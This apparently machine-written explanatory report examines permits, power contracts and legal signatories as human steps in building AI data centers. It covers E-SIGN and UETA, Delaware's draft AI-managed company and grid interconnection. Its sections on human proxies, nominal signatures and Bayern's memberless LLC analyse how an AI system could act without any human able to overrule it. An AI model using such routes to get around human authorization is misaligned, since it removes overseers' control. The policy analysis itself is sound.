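# Permits, power contracts and legal signatories as human steps in scaling AI development

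## Why scaling AI involves permits, contracts and signatures

Scaling AI development means giving AI systems more computing power, or compute, while developers train them and while customers use them. The computers sit in data centers, which also house power and cooling equipment. To build a large data center in the United States, a company must acquire land, get permits from local and state governments, sign contracts with an electric utility and buy chips. Law and institutions currently reserve these acts for people and for organizations that people run. AI systems are taking over a growing share of the technical work of AI development, so these acts could remain human steps in an otherwise automated process.

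### Why compute matters

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text through a vast number of simple calculations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview from the research organization Epoch AI, puts a recent training run at a leading company at around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, finishing them would take about 400 million years. Companies instead run hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), at the same time. They also use many times as much computing power on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run, so a shortage of chips slows research as well as limiting the size of the finished model.

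The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that using more computing power in initial training still improves models' capabilities, and that models also do better on hard problems when they can use more of it before answering. The report describes progress through 2030 as uncertain and names energy as one bottleneck that could slow it. Developers are still building as if growth will continue. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

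Better software can get more out of existing hardware, and a sufficiently capable AI might find many such improvements. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects that AI systems growing without people would first make their own code more efficient, then exhaust those gains and need more chips, buildings and power plants. If she is right, better software only delays the need for new sites.

### The running example

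A hypothetical one-gigawatt data center on private land in the United States would use enough electricity for around a million American homes. The gigawatt covers the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of 1.3 between total power and the power available to the computers, which leaves about 770 megawatts for computing. A site of that size is large but no longer exceptional. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, already has about 824 megawatts of computing capacity, and Microsoft plans about 2,263 megawatts at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by 2028.

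Four things must exist before such a site can run.

An AI data center first needs land. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the Abilene site at 875 acres. The buildings need elaborate liquid cooling, because one cabinet of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. At Epoch AI's typical figures, the example would cost roughly $30 billion, about two thirds of it for chips and other computing hardware.

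Power is the hardest of the four to arrange. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for the US Congress, describes three options: buying from the local utility, contracting with a particular power plant, or building a plant that feeds the site directly. Most developers prefer to buy from the utility, as does the company in the example. It keeps diesel generators for outages and may run gas turbines until the grid connection is ready, as was planned at Abilene. To the utility, the company is a large load, meaning a single customer big enough to fall under special rules. The studies, agreement and construction needed to connect the site to the grid are called interconnection.

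No single federal permit covers a whole data-center project. Federal law applies to particular parts of it, and state and local governments decide where a data center may be built. Ungovr's *United States*, an online guide to data-center law, gives a generic order for the approvals and utility services. The table condenses that order and adds the equipment purchases, which can happen at the same time.

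| Legal act, in typical order | Whose agreement or decision it needs |
|---|---|
| Deed or lease for the site | The landowner |
| Environmental review, where a federal action or state statute triggers it | The responsible government agency |
| Land-use approval, with rezoning if current zoning excludes the project | The city or county |
| Grid interconnection and power contract; gas, water and sewer service | The utilities, under terms that regulators oversee |
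| Building, grading and stormwater permits | Local building officials; state or federal environmental agency |
| Air permit for backup generators | State or district air regulator |
| Agreements on local incentives, where the parties negotiate them | The city or county |
| Purchase contracts for chips and other equipment | The suppliers |
| Export license, if chips or technology go abroad or serve certain users | The federal government |

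Several of these steps usually happen in parallel, and some projects don't need all of them. For instance, a private project on private land often needs no federal environmental review.

Published construction times can leave out the early steps. Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The low figure is xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. Epoch AI counts from visible land clearing or construction, so these times exclude any earlier months of rezoning hearings or utility negotiations.

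### What makes a step human

The claim that a step "needs a human" is ambiguous because the human can be needed for different reasons. The air permit for the diesel generators involves four. An engineer has to estimate what the generators will emit, a company has to apply for the permit and hold it, and an official at the state agency has to grant it. The state must also have someone to fine if the generators run for longer than the permit allows.

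These steps need people partly because they take skill. Someone must draw the site plan, model the electrical load, draft the power contract and answer the regulator's questions. People have done this work because nothing else could, and they won't be needed for it once a machine does it well enough.

Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and take on duties in one's own name. US law gives it to natural persons (human beings) and to other legal persons such as companies, which act through people. AI systems are currently neither. A signatory is the person whose signature or certification gives a document its legal effect. Because capacity depends on status, the signature binds the company to a lease even if the software that drafted it can explain the terms far better than the signatory can.

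An official's decision has force because of the office they hold. DLA Piper's *Data center development* (2026) notes that large campuses typically need rezoning, special-use approvals or other discretionary reviews, in which decision-makers can use their own judgment. Politics can also affect permits. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator in September 2026 to pause all permits for data-center projects. For almost two months, Thomas's firm saw no permits for gas plants meant to power data centers. In November, after Abbott had lost his bid for re-election, the agency approved 2.9 gigawatts of these plants within a few days. His successor has promised a longer pause, and a better-written application would not get a project past either one.

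The last reason is liability. The other side wants someone who can be made to pay or whom a court can punish. A utility that builds new lines for one customer could be left with the cost if the customer walks away. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) reports that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House pledge in March 2026 to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They also pledged to negotiate "take-or-pay" rates, under which a customer owes money for agreed power whether or not it uses it. Such promises are worth something because the companies have assets. Courts can also fine a company, but they can send only a natural person to prison.

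Greater AI capability directly removes the need for human skill, but not the need for human authorization. A model that can design a whole site overnight still cannot sign the lease, and county board members still decide how to vote, however good the brief they receive. Capability can help indirectly, since clearer applications may win faster approval, agency staff may use AI to complete their reviews, and legislators impressed by AI's abilities may change the rules. Each of these outcomes still depends on the choices of a person or institution.

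### Full automation, AI research and AI production

Cotra's definition of full automation is mainly about skill. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, set it out in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI research and development would count as fully automated if the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and see its technical progress, as measured by relevant benchmarks, slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary". At the time, she thought progress would more or less stop without those staff, and she gave full automation a 10% chance by the end of 2026. A month later, she wrote in the same newsletter that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

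Later that year she placed the definition on a longer scale that applies to any sector of the economy. *Y* is the sector's output with people and machines both working, *M* is its output if all the people left, and *H* is its output if all the machines left.

1. Adequacy is the point at which *M* first rises above zero. Machines can keep the sector going on their own, however badly.
2. Parity is the point at which *M* first exceeds *H*. Losing the machines would now hurt more than losing the people.
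3. Supremacy is the point at which *M* first exceeds *Y*. People have become a net cost, and output would rise if they left.

The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, yet farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters produce nothing without people to run them. Her example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner only slows a strong program down. Full automation in the 25% sense corresponds to *M* above three quarters of *Y*, which she puts somewhat beyond parity. However, the 25% test involves removing only one company's technical staff, while the three thresholds involve removing everyone from a sector, including the people who sign its contracts.

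In the same post in Planned Obsolescence, she applies the scale to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI research means improving AI systems. AI production covers everything that goes into making and running them, including chips, chip factories, those factories' suppliers and power plants. She thought research adequacy was very close, with parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that. Production would follow, and from that point she sees it as mainly a matter of deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots and other machinery for it to operate.

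Nearly every act in the table falls on the production side. Rezoning a field or contracting for a gigawatt of power does not itself improve an algorithm, but research depends on compute, so researchers can run fewer experiments if a data center opens a year late. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, draws the boundary differently. It counts the design and manufacture of better hardware as AI research and development insofar as it improves AI, and notes that the work of a whole organization also depends on raising money and on buying or renting computers. On that broader view, a purchase contract that only a company can sign is much closer to the research process than it is in Cotra's scheme.

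One question is whether AI systems can get these acts done through human proxies, people who perform an act after an AI system has made the decision behind it. An example is a company director who signs whatever contracts the system selects. If willing signatories are easy to find, the need for legal capacity may barely slow AI scaling. An official's decision is harder to obtain this way, because a developer cannot lawfully buy a zoning board's vote the way it can hire a director.

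The acts may also limit the pace of automation however capable AI becomes. Whether they do depends largely on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the earliest date on which a project can finish. A permit that takes three months delays the project by the full three months if nobody may break ground without it, but causes no delay if construction crews are busy elsewhere on the site in the meantime.

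Informed people disagree about how large the effect is. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks together would delay widespread adoption of AI within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist, because the industry is not heavily regulated, likes new technology and can buy or build the parts of its supply chain that lag. But her estimate is about how fast the industry would put AI to work, so it is weak evidence of how fast a county would approve a building. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote in 2025 that US projects face "yearslong delays" from overlapping permits, approvals for transmission lines and grid connections. Anthropic wants to build, so it has a reason to stress the obstacles, but Lawson and colleagues, who have no such stake, also find that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data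 center. Neither account separates the time a project spends waiting for a decision from the time it spends waiting for equipment and construction crews. Only the decision is a human step in the legal sense, and robots might one day shorten the wait for equipment and crews.

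## Who can sign: software, companies and people

A company's software can already make binding contracts in the United States without anyone at the company reading them. But board resolutions, tax registrations, engineering drawings and some permit applications need a particular human being, or someone senior enough to answer for the contents. No state lets an AI system hold a contract in its own name. Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI system would manage, while four other states have passed laws against treating AI as a person.

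### Contracts made by software

Suppose the company building the one-gigawatt site assigns an AI system to buy electrical equipment. The system accepts an offer from a supplier's sales software overnight, and no employee of either firm sees the terms until morning. Two statutes make the resulting contract enforceable.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers transactions in interstate and foreign commerce. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without an individual reviewing the action at the time, and the law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough for modern AI agents. Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, so long as what they did is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has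 adopted, gives more detail on how such contracts form. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, that state's version of UETA's section 14, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. It also covers an individual who deals with a program, such as a customer of an online shop.

Both statutes bind the person behind the program, not the program. E-SIGN defines a person as an individual, a company or some other legal entity, and software is none of these. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it, and explain that the intention to contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law likewise treats programs as instruments of their users. An electronic agent is therefore not an agent in the ordinary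 legal sense of a person who acts on another's behalf and owes duties of their own. The supplier in the example has a contract with the company, and neither the supplier nor the AI system can sue the other.

Courts had reached the same result long before these statutes. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. Companies still try to avoid responsibility for their software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost.

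Attribution is harder when a system exceeds its instructions, for example if the company capped orders at $50 million and the system committed to $80 million of transformers. Baker McKenzie notes that E-SIGN leaves courts to decide when attribution is appropriate, and that few US decisions deal explicitly with AI agents. The firm expects courts to borrow from agency law, which distinguishes the authority a company gave from the authority its conduct led others to believe it had given. If the supplier could show that the company had given the system its purchasing login and paid for earlier orders without complaint, the company would probably have to pay.

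Mistakes raise a similar problem, because legal outcomes often depend on what a party knew, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when nobody was watching. Singapore's highest court considered this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked to the knowledge of the programmer who had written the software and upheld the trades. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules better than a model that picks its own strategy in ways no programmer could have predicted. UETA's drafters anticipated autonomous programs in their 1999 comments and left courts to adapt the definition.

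None of this obliges a supplier to deal with software. E-SIGN doesn't require private parties to accept electronic records or signatures. The act, as reproduced by OpenJurist, defines an electronic signature as one that "a person" adopts with the intent to sign. A company counts as a person, so its software can apply the signature for it, but a cautious counterparty may want to know which individual approved the deal. Utilities, lenders and chip suppliers that commit large sums commonly ask for a named officer, evidence of board approval and a certificate listing who may sign for the company. These demands come from commercial caution, so the parties could drop them without a change in the law.

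Signing requirements are stricter for land than for equipment. To protect its title, the company needs to record its deed with the county, and recording offices generally require a notary's acknowledgment of the signature. The individual who signs must appear before the notary, in person or, in most states, by video. So an AI system could buy electrical transformers on its own but would need a human to complete the purchase of the land they stand on.

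### Roles that need a human being

People in several legal roles sign the documents for a data-center project. Some rules explicitly require the signer to be a natural person, while others only assume it.

| Role | Does the text require a human being? | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a Delaware corporation | Yes, expressly | Managing the company or overseeing those who do |
| Responsible party for a federal tax number | Yes, expressly, unless the applicant is a government body | Controlling the company and its money |
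| Notary | Yes | Checking the identity of the individual who signs |
| Professional engineer | Yes, because the license to seal plans goes to individuals | Supervising a design and sealing it |
| Responsible official for a federal air operating permit | By implication | Certifying an application after reasonable inquiry |
| Empowered official for arms exports | By implication | Checking an application, with the freedom to refuse to sign |
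| Applicant for a chip export license | No, a company can apply | Having authority over the export |

Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a board of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person". The section does not specify how a director should reach a decision, but a director who approves everything unread takes some risk. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without having read the documents. The legislature responded by letting corporations protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. If a company's only owner wants an AI system in charge, hardly anyone has a reason to sue the director for following its decisions, at least while the company can pay its debts.

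A developer can avoid having a board by using a limited liability company (LLC), a simpler form that developers often use to hold individual sites. A Delaware LLC needs no directors, and another company can manage it. In Britain, however, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person.

Whatever its legal form, the company needs an employer identification number, the federal tax number it uses to hire staff, file returns and open bank accounts. It applies on Form SS-4, which asks for a "responsible party". The form's instructions define this as the person who ultimately owns or controls the entity, and require it to be an individual unless the applicant is a government body. Under the IRS's staff manual *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), staff reject an application from a private company that gives another entity's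 number instead of an individual's, and they issue only one new number per responsible party per day. The manual also requires a handwritten signature on any authorization for the agency to discuss the application with a third party.

An AI system that works through human proxies could use one willing person as the responsible party for many companies, but the daily limit would prevent that person from registering a thousand of them overnight. The form cannot verify whether the person really exercises control. Someone who only follows an AI system's recommendations still has the legal power to stop, and the definition depends on that power.

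For most company customers, federal rules also require banks to identify one individual with significant responsibility for managing the business. Governments can lift such requirements quickly. In March 2025, for example, the US Treasury dropped a separate rule that would have required most American companies to report their owners to its financial-crime bureau.

The air permit for the backup generators requires a different kind of signatory. If the generators could emit enough to make the site a major source of pollution, the company needs a federal operating permit, and a "responsible official" must certify the application. Under 40 CFR 70.2, that official is a president, secretary, treasurer or senior vice-president of the corporation, someone with similar decision-making functions, or in some cases the person who runs the facility. The definition is written for organizations whose senior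 posts are held by people, but it doesn't contain the words "natural person". Delaware's statute expressly limits directors, but not officers, to human beings. A company might conceivably name an AI system its vice-president for operations and submit the form. The agency would almost certainly refuse it, because software has no recognized capacity to give the certification.

That certification, under 40 CFR 70.5(d), states that the contents are true, accurate and complete, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". An AI system can calculate the emissions and check every figure, but the official still has to form the belief. It is unclear how much inquiry is reasonable when a reliable system has prepared the application, and the answer will probably change as these systems build a track record. Under the Clean Air Act, a person who knowingly makes a false material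 statement can go to prison for up to two years.

The rules are stricter for engineers. States license individuals to practice engineering, and building officials generally require a licensed engineer's seal on structural and electrical plans. State boards typically let engineers seal only work they did themselves or directly supervised, and can suspend those who break this rule. Supervision is an awkward concept to apply to software. An engineer probably meets the requirement by setting the design requirements, following the design as it develops and checking the results, but probably not by just stamping the finished file. If an AI system can produce a full set of drawings in an hour, the speed of this step depends on how long a conscientious engineer takes to review them.

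Arms exports have the strictest requirements for signatories. A company that wants a license to export military equipment must apply through an "empowered official". Under 22 CFR 120.67, this official must be a US person whom the applicant directly employs in a position with authority over policy or management. The official must understand the export laws and the penalties for breaking them, and must have independent authority to look into any aspect of the transaction, verify that it is legal, and refuse to sign without reprisal from the employer.

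AI chip exports normally fall under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, not the arms export rules. A company can be the applicant and can file online through anyone it authorizes. Both sets of rules punish false statements, but only the arms rules require the company to appoint someone internally who is free to stop the application. This shows that chip exports could have such a safeguard.

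These differences affect how easily an AI system could work through a human proxy. A nominal signature is one whose signer adds no judgment, so any other willing signer would do as well. It can satisfy the rules for a responsible party on a tax form, and for most purposes it is enough for the director of a company with one owner. On an air permit, a set of structural drawings or an arms-export application, a nominal signature breaks the rules. Enforcement is weak, because nobody watches the official make a reasonable inquiry and regulators usually ask about it only after something has gone wrong. The main deterrent is that the official could be prosecuted and the engineer could lose a career.

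### Companies without members

All these rules assume that somebody stands behind the company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles published in 2014 and 2015 that US law already allows a company with nobody behind it. An LLC's owners are its "members", and they set its internal rules in a contract called an operating agreement. Bayern's method takes three steps:

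1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That member adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as an AI system decides.
3. The member withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members at all.

The LLC is still a legal person that can own property and make contracts, but its instructions now come only from software. On this account, the AI system gets the practical use of the company's legal capacity without becoming a legal person itself, and no human has the power to overrule it.

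The main obstacle is that under the revised uniform act on LLCs, which many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because the act's list of rules that an agreement may not override does not include it. In case a court disagreed, he also suggested two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member.

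The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts reading the statutes as a whole would reject the memberless LLC. Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, accepted most of Bayern's reasoning in an article the same year and found it alarming. He argued that a company controlled by software has no owner to punish, and that states competing for incorporation fees have little incentive to close the loophole. Delaware's LLC statute supports Bayern's argument less than the uniform act does. A Delaware LLC with no members dissolves unless, within 90 days or another period set in its LLC agreement, a new member joins or the last member's representative continues the company.

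Scherer seems to have the stronger argument about how a judge would rule, since a court has little reason to stretch a rule about abandoned companies into permission to run one indefinitely. The method also has a practical weakness. The founder was the responsible party for the company's tax number, and when that changes, the company must give the IRS another individual's name within 60 days. Its bank will want to know who is in charge. A memberless LLC might hold some cryptocurrency for years without anyone noticing, but it could hardly borrow money to build a data center. Lenders and utilities would ask who was behind it well before the question reached a court.

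### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is small but important because more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies have registered there. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), a state advisory body, reported that one of its subcommittees was working on a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which selected firms get exemptions from some rules. The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dated June 2, 2026, would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose manager must be an AI agent.

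As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A state representative on the subcommittee told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organization, that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need the votes of three fifths of each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

An AIC would be a legal person with a single owner, called its member. An AI manager would run the business, and the AIC could contract and own property. Unlike Bayern's company, an AIC would dissolve if it no longer had a member. One AIC could not own another, which would prevent chains of AI-managed companies with no ordinary person or firm at the top. If the AIC lost its AI manager, the member would have to appoint a new one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

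*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as "a person or an entity". The draft's general definition does include individuals, but its sandbox provisions admit only entities organized under Delaware law, and each participant becomes the sole member of the AIC it forms. During the trial, every AIC would therefore belong to another company or similar body, which would itself act through people.

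The member would also have to contribute enough cash or equivalent assets at the start to make the AIC "adequately capitalized", and add more when needed. Among other tests, the AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or equivalents. Creditors can enforce the member's duty to contribute. In return, the member is generally not liable for the AIC's debts. It loses that protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or lets it do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

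The draft goes further than E-SIGN on signatures. The AI manager must document every action it takes in a signed record, and a signature requires a "present intent to authenticate or adopt" the record. The draft therefore counts the AI agent as a "person" when it acts as manager and presumes that it intended whatever it did. The draft also presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training. Under that presumption, the relevant knowledge in the Singapore case would be the system's instead of its programmer's.

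The member must still sign the certificate that forms the company and nearly all later filings with the state, and whoever signs affirms the contents under penalty of perjury. An agent may sign for the member if the filing affirms that the agent has authority. The AIC can sue in its own name, but only the member can start the case. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could do almost anything in business, including filing lawsuits, but under the draft's text they would need the member to file one.

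The draft excludes only banking outright. The sandbox would close 30 months after the law took effect in practice, and each participant would have to finish its test within 24 months of registration. A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose the participants. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its status, the expected end date and the fact that Delaware does not endorse it. It could test its business only with other entities, so it could not sell to individuals but could buy from a utility or a chipmaker.

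An AIC could in principle sign the purchase contracts for the example site, but it would be a poor fit for the project as a whole. Construction alone can take more than two years, so a 24-month test might end before the site was finished, and a power contract would last much longer than the test. The application has to explain how the member would honor commitments that outlast the trial, and a utility would probably want the member, or a richer parent company, to guarantee those commitments from the start. The exemptions cover only Delaware's own rules, so if the site were in Texas, the Texas air regulator and the IRS would still require human signatories.

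Supporters say the AIC would make it easier to hold someone accountable for AI activity. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents are already making transactions with no one clearly accountable when things go wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal identity gives responsibility and damages "a defined target". The law article *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues for a related idea, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AIs run. It would sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and its registration would tie what the AI did to a human owner.

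Callahan overstates the gap. Under E-SIGN and UETA, a company that lets an AI system buy transformers already has to pay for them, and Baker McKenzie concludes that the company and its people are generally accountable. California goes further in cases of alleged harm by barring a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An AIC would give a supplier certainty about the AI's authority. The supplier could rely on a statute that puts the AI in charge of everything within the company's stated purpose, instead of arguing over whether an $80 million order exceeded the system's instructions. It would also benefit from a capital requirement and a log of the manager's actions.

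However, a supplier might be worse off with an AIC's signature than with the developer's. If the developer's own software places an order, the developer is liable for it with everything it owns. An order from an AIC is backed only by what the AIC holds and what the member must add. Zeberkiewicz named this protection for owners as the incentive to join the trial. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Any LLC protects its owners, but an LLC's human managers can be liable for their own wrongdoing, while an AI manager has nothing of its own to lose.

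That objection reached Congress on October 26, 2026, when James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's part in the plan. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The House committee's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, put "Lack of Transparency" in its headline. The draft gives that criticism some support. It exempts participants' submissions from the state's public-records law and largely shields from court review the decisions of the committee that Patibanda-Sanchez would chair as Secretary of State. Patibanda-Sanchez made the public case for the AIC jointly with the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it.

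Signing contracts is, by itself, a weak reason to create a new kind of company such as the AIC. An ordinary LLC with a human manager can let an AI system choose its suppliers and place its orders today. With an AIC, the developer would not need that manager, who may already do very little in routine purchases. The AIC would have a larger effect on who pays when purchases go wrong.

### State laws against AI personhood

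Other states have moved in the opposite direction and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" such as rivers. North Dakota added a similar exclusion to its general definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, on a list that also includes plants, land and the weather. Tennessee has since excluded AI from its statutory definitions. As the lists suggest, some of these laws respond as much to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and animals as to worry about software.

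Such laws would stop a court or agency from deciding that an AI system could own the data center or be a party to its power contract. The immediate effect is small, because judges in these states were not about to do that. An AI system can still buy transformers on a company's behalf in Idaho or North Dakota, with the company as the legal buyer, because E-SIGN and UETA do not depend on treating the system as a person.

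It is less clear whether these laws would apply to a Delaware AIC. The company is the legal person and the AI only manages it, so an Idaho court could enforce a contract with the AIC without granting the AI personhood. But the Delaware draft counts the AI manager as a "person", so a Utah agency might refuse a document the manager had signed, on the ground that accepting it would recognize the AI's personhood. The member could solve the problem by signing instead.

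Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them personhood. Its best-known provision would bar them from marrying. The provisions most important to companies would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity and from owning or controlling property. Responsibility for harm would fall on the people and organizations behind the system.

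The bill would prevent Ohio from creating anything like an AIC. Applying it to a company formed in Delaware would be harder, because American courts normally leave a company's internal management to the law of the state that formed it. Ohio could perhaps refuse to register an AIC to do business there, but the AIC's owner could then buy the Ohio site through an ordinary LLC. The ban on controlling property could be more disruptive, because a court that read "control" broadly might apply the ban to an AI system that moves money between a company's accounts, even when the company owns the money and a human treasurer set the limits.

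Even Ohio's bill would allow the simplest arrangement, in which a company appoints a human president who reads and approves the AI system's recommendation each morning. The president is the officer, the company owns the property, and the AI system holds no position. A ban on AI managers might make this arrangement more common, since a business that wanted an AI system in charge would have to find a person to hold the title. Having a person to sue or prosecute would help anyone the company harms, but that person would not necessarily be making the decisions.

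Laws about personhood determine who can sign, but they don't stop an officer from signing whatever an AI system has written. A legislature that wanted people to make the decisions would have to regulate how officers reach them. The air-permit rule does this by requiring reasonable inquiry, and the arms-export rule does it by protecting the right to refuse.

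## Connecting to the grid and contracting for power

The company's one-gigawatt site needs a utility willing to serve it and, usually, new lines and substations. Software can already do much of the engineering needed before they are built. The utility wants a long-term commitment to pay from a customer with enough money to honor it.

How long it takes to connect to the grid and contract for power depends on where the site is. Six regional grid operators under federal authority, together with their member utilities, serve nearly two thirds of the country's electricity load (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The largest is PJM Interconnection, which covers 13 states between Illinois and the Atlantic coast. Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid across much of the Great Plains. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates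 interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while state commissions regulate what utilities charge retail customers such as data centers. Most of Texas has a separate grid, largely outside FERC's authority.

### From load request to construction

The company starts by sending a load request to the local utility, describing where the site is, how much power it will need and how quickly that demand will grow. An AI system can prepare the request from the site design and submit it through the company's account, since a request commits the company to very little.

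PJM has no queue for large loads. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), the operator relies on utilities to report them for a demand forecast it revises each year. It began collecting submissions in July 2026, twelve utilities presented theirs on September 29, and the new forecast is due in January 2027. For the forecast's early years, PJM looks for firm commitments, such as a signed service or construction agreement.

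Next, the company must show that it controls the site, usually with a deed, a lease or an option to buy, and pay for the first study. A 2025 Texas law sets a minimum study fee of $100,000 for anyone who wants to connect 75 megawatts or more. That is about $3 for every million dollars spent on a $30 billion project. The law also requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Once the company has the land, this step takes days or weeks.

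Mistakes in the paperwork can cause long delays. Oklo, a nuclear developer, applied in April 2026 to connect a 750-megawatt power project in Virginia to PJM's grid. PJM found six deficiencies in May and five more possible ones in June, including a modeling report that Oklo had not resubmitted. It removed the project from the study cycle in August. Oklo maintained that it had fixed the first six in time, but FERC rejected its complaint in September (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*). Oklo put the delay at 18 months or more (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*). Power plants and data centers currently go through different procedures, but both involve long technical submissions. An AI system could help a great deal with these, because checking a file against a list of requirements takes no legal authority.

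Engineers at the utility and the grid operator then simulate the grid with the new load attached. Suppose two lines feed the area around the site, each able to carry 1,200 megawatts, and existing customers use 800 megawatts. With a 1,000-megawatt data center running, the lines would carry 900 megawatts each, which is within their limits. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 1,800 megawatts and would overload. A third line would solve the problem, because if any one line failed, the other two would carry 900 megawatts each. In a real study, engineers repeat this test for thousands of possible failures, in different seasons and future years.

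The engineers also model the first seconds after a fault. On July 22, 2026, a routine disturbance led data centers in PJM's region to switch nearly 3.9 gigawatts of demand to their own generators without warning, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM has since proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through such disturbances. In October, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid asked FERC to let it register the owners and operators of large computing loads, which would give it a named party to hold to those standards.

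PJM currently expects these studies to take about two years, while SPP aims to finish in 90 days under a special process for large loads. The difficulty of the calculations can't explain so wide a gap. *Large Load Reform*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that grid operators designed most existing procedures for power plants and for gradual growth in demand. A two-year study can also include long waits for data, for other applicants' decisions, and for engineers to redo their work after a large project withdraws.

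Grid connection studies list the upgrades needed and estimate their costs. Someone then has to pay for any new transmission line, which other customers may also use. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates how costs are divided among utilities and other buyers of transmission service, and state commissions do the same for the households and businesses those utilities supply. An AI system can calculate who benefits from a line, but deciding how to divide the bill fairly is a legal and political matter. That decision takes little extra time when existing rules cover it, but a dispute can add months.

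The company and the utility then sign a service agreement, which fixes the capacity, the schedule and the payments. Even experienced customers can have trouble agreeing on these terms. Howland (2026) reported in the trade publication Utility Dive in August that Microsoft and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood were disputing the terms of agreements to serve planned data centers in Wisconsin and Illinois.

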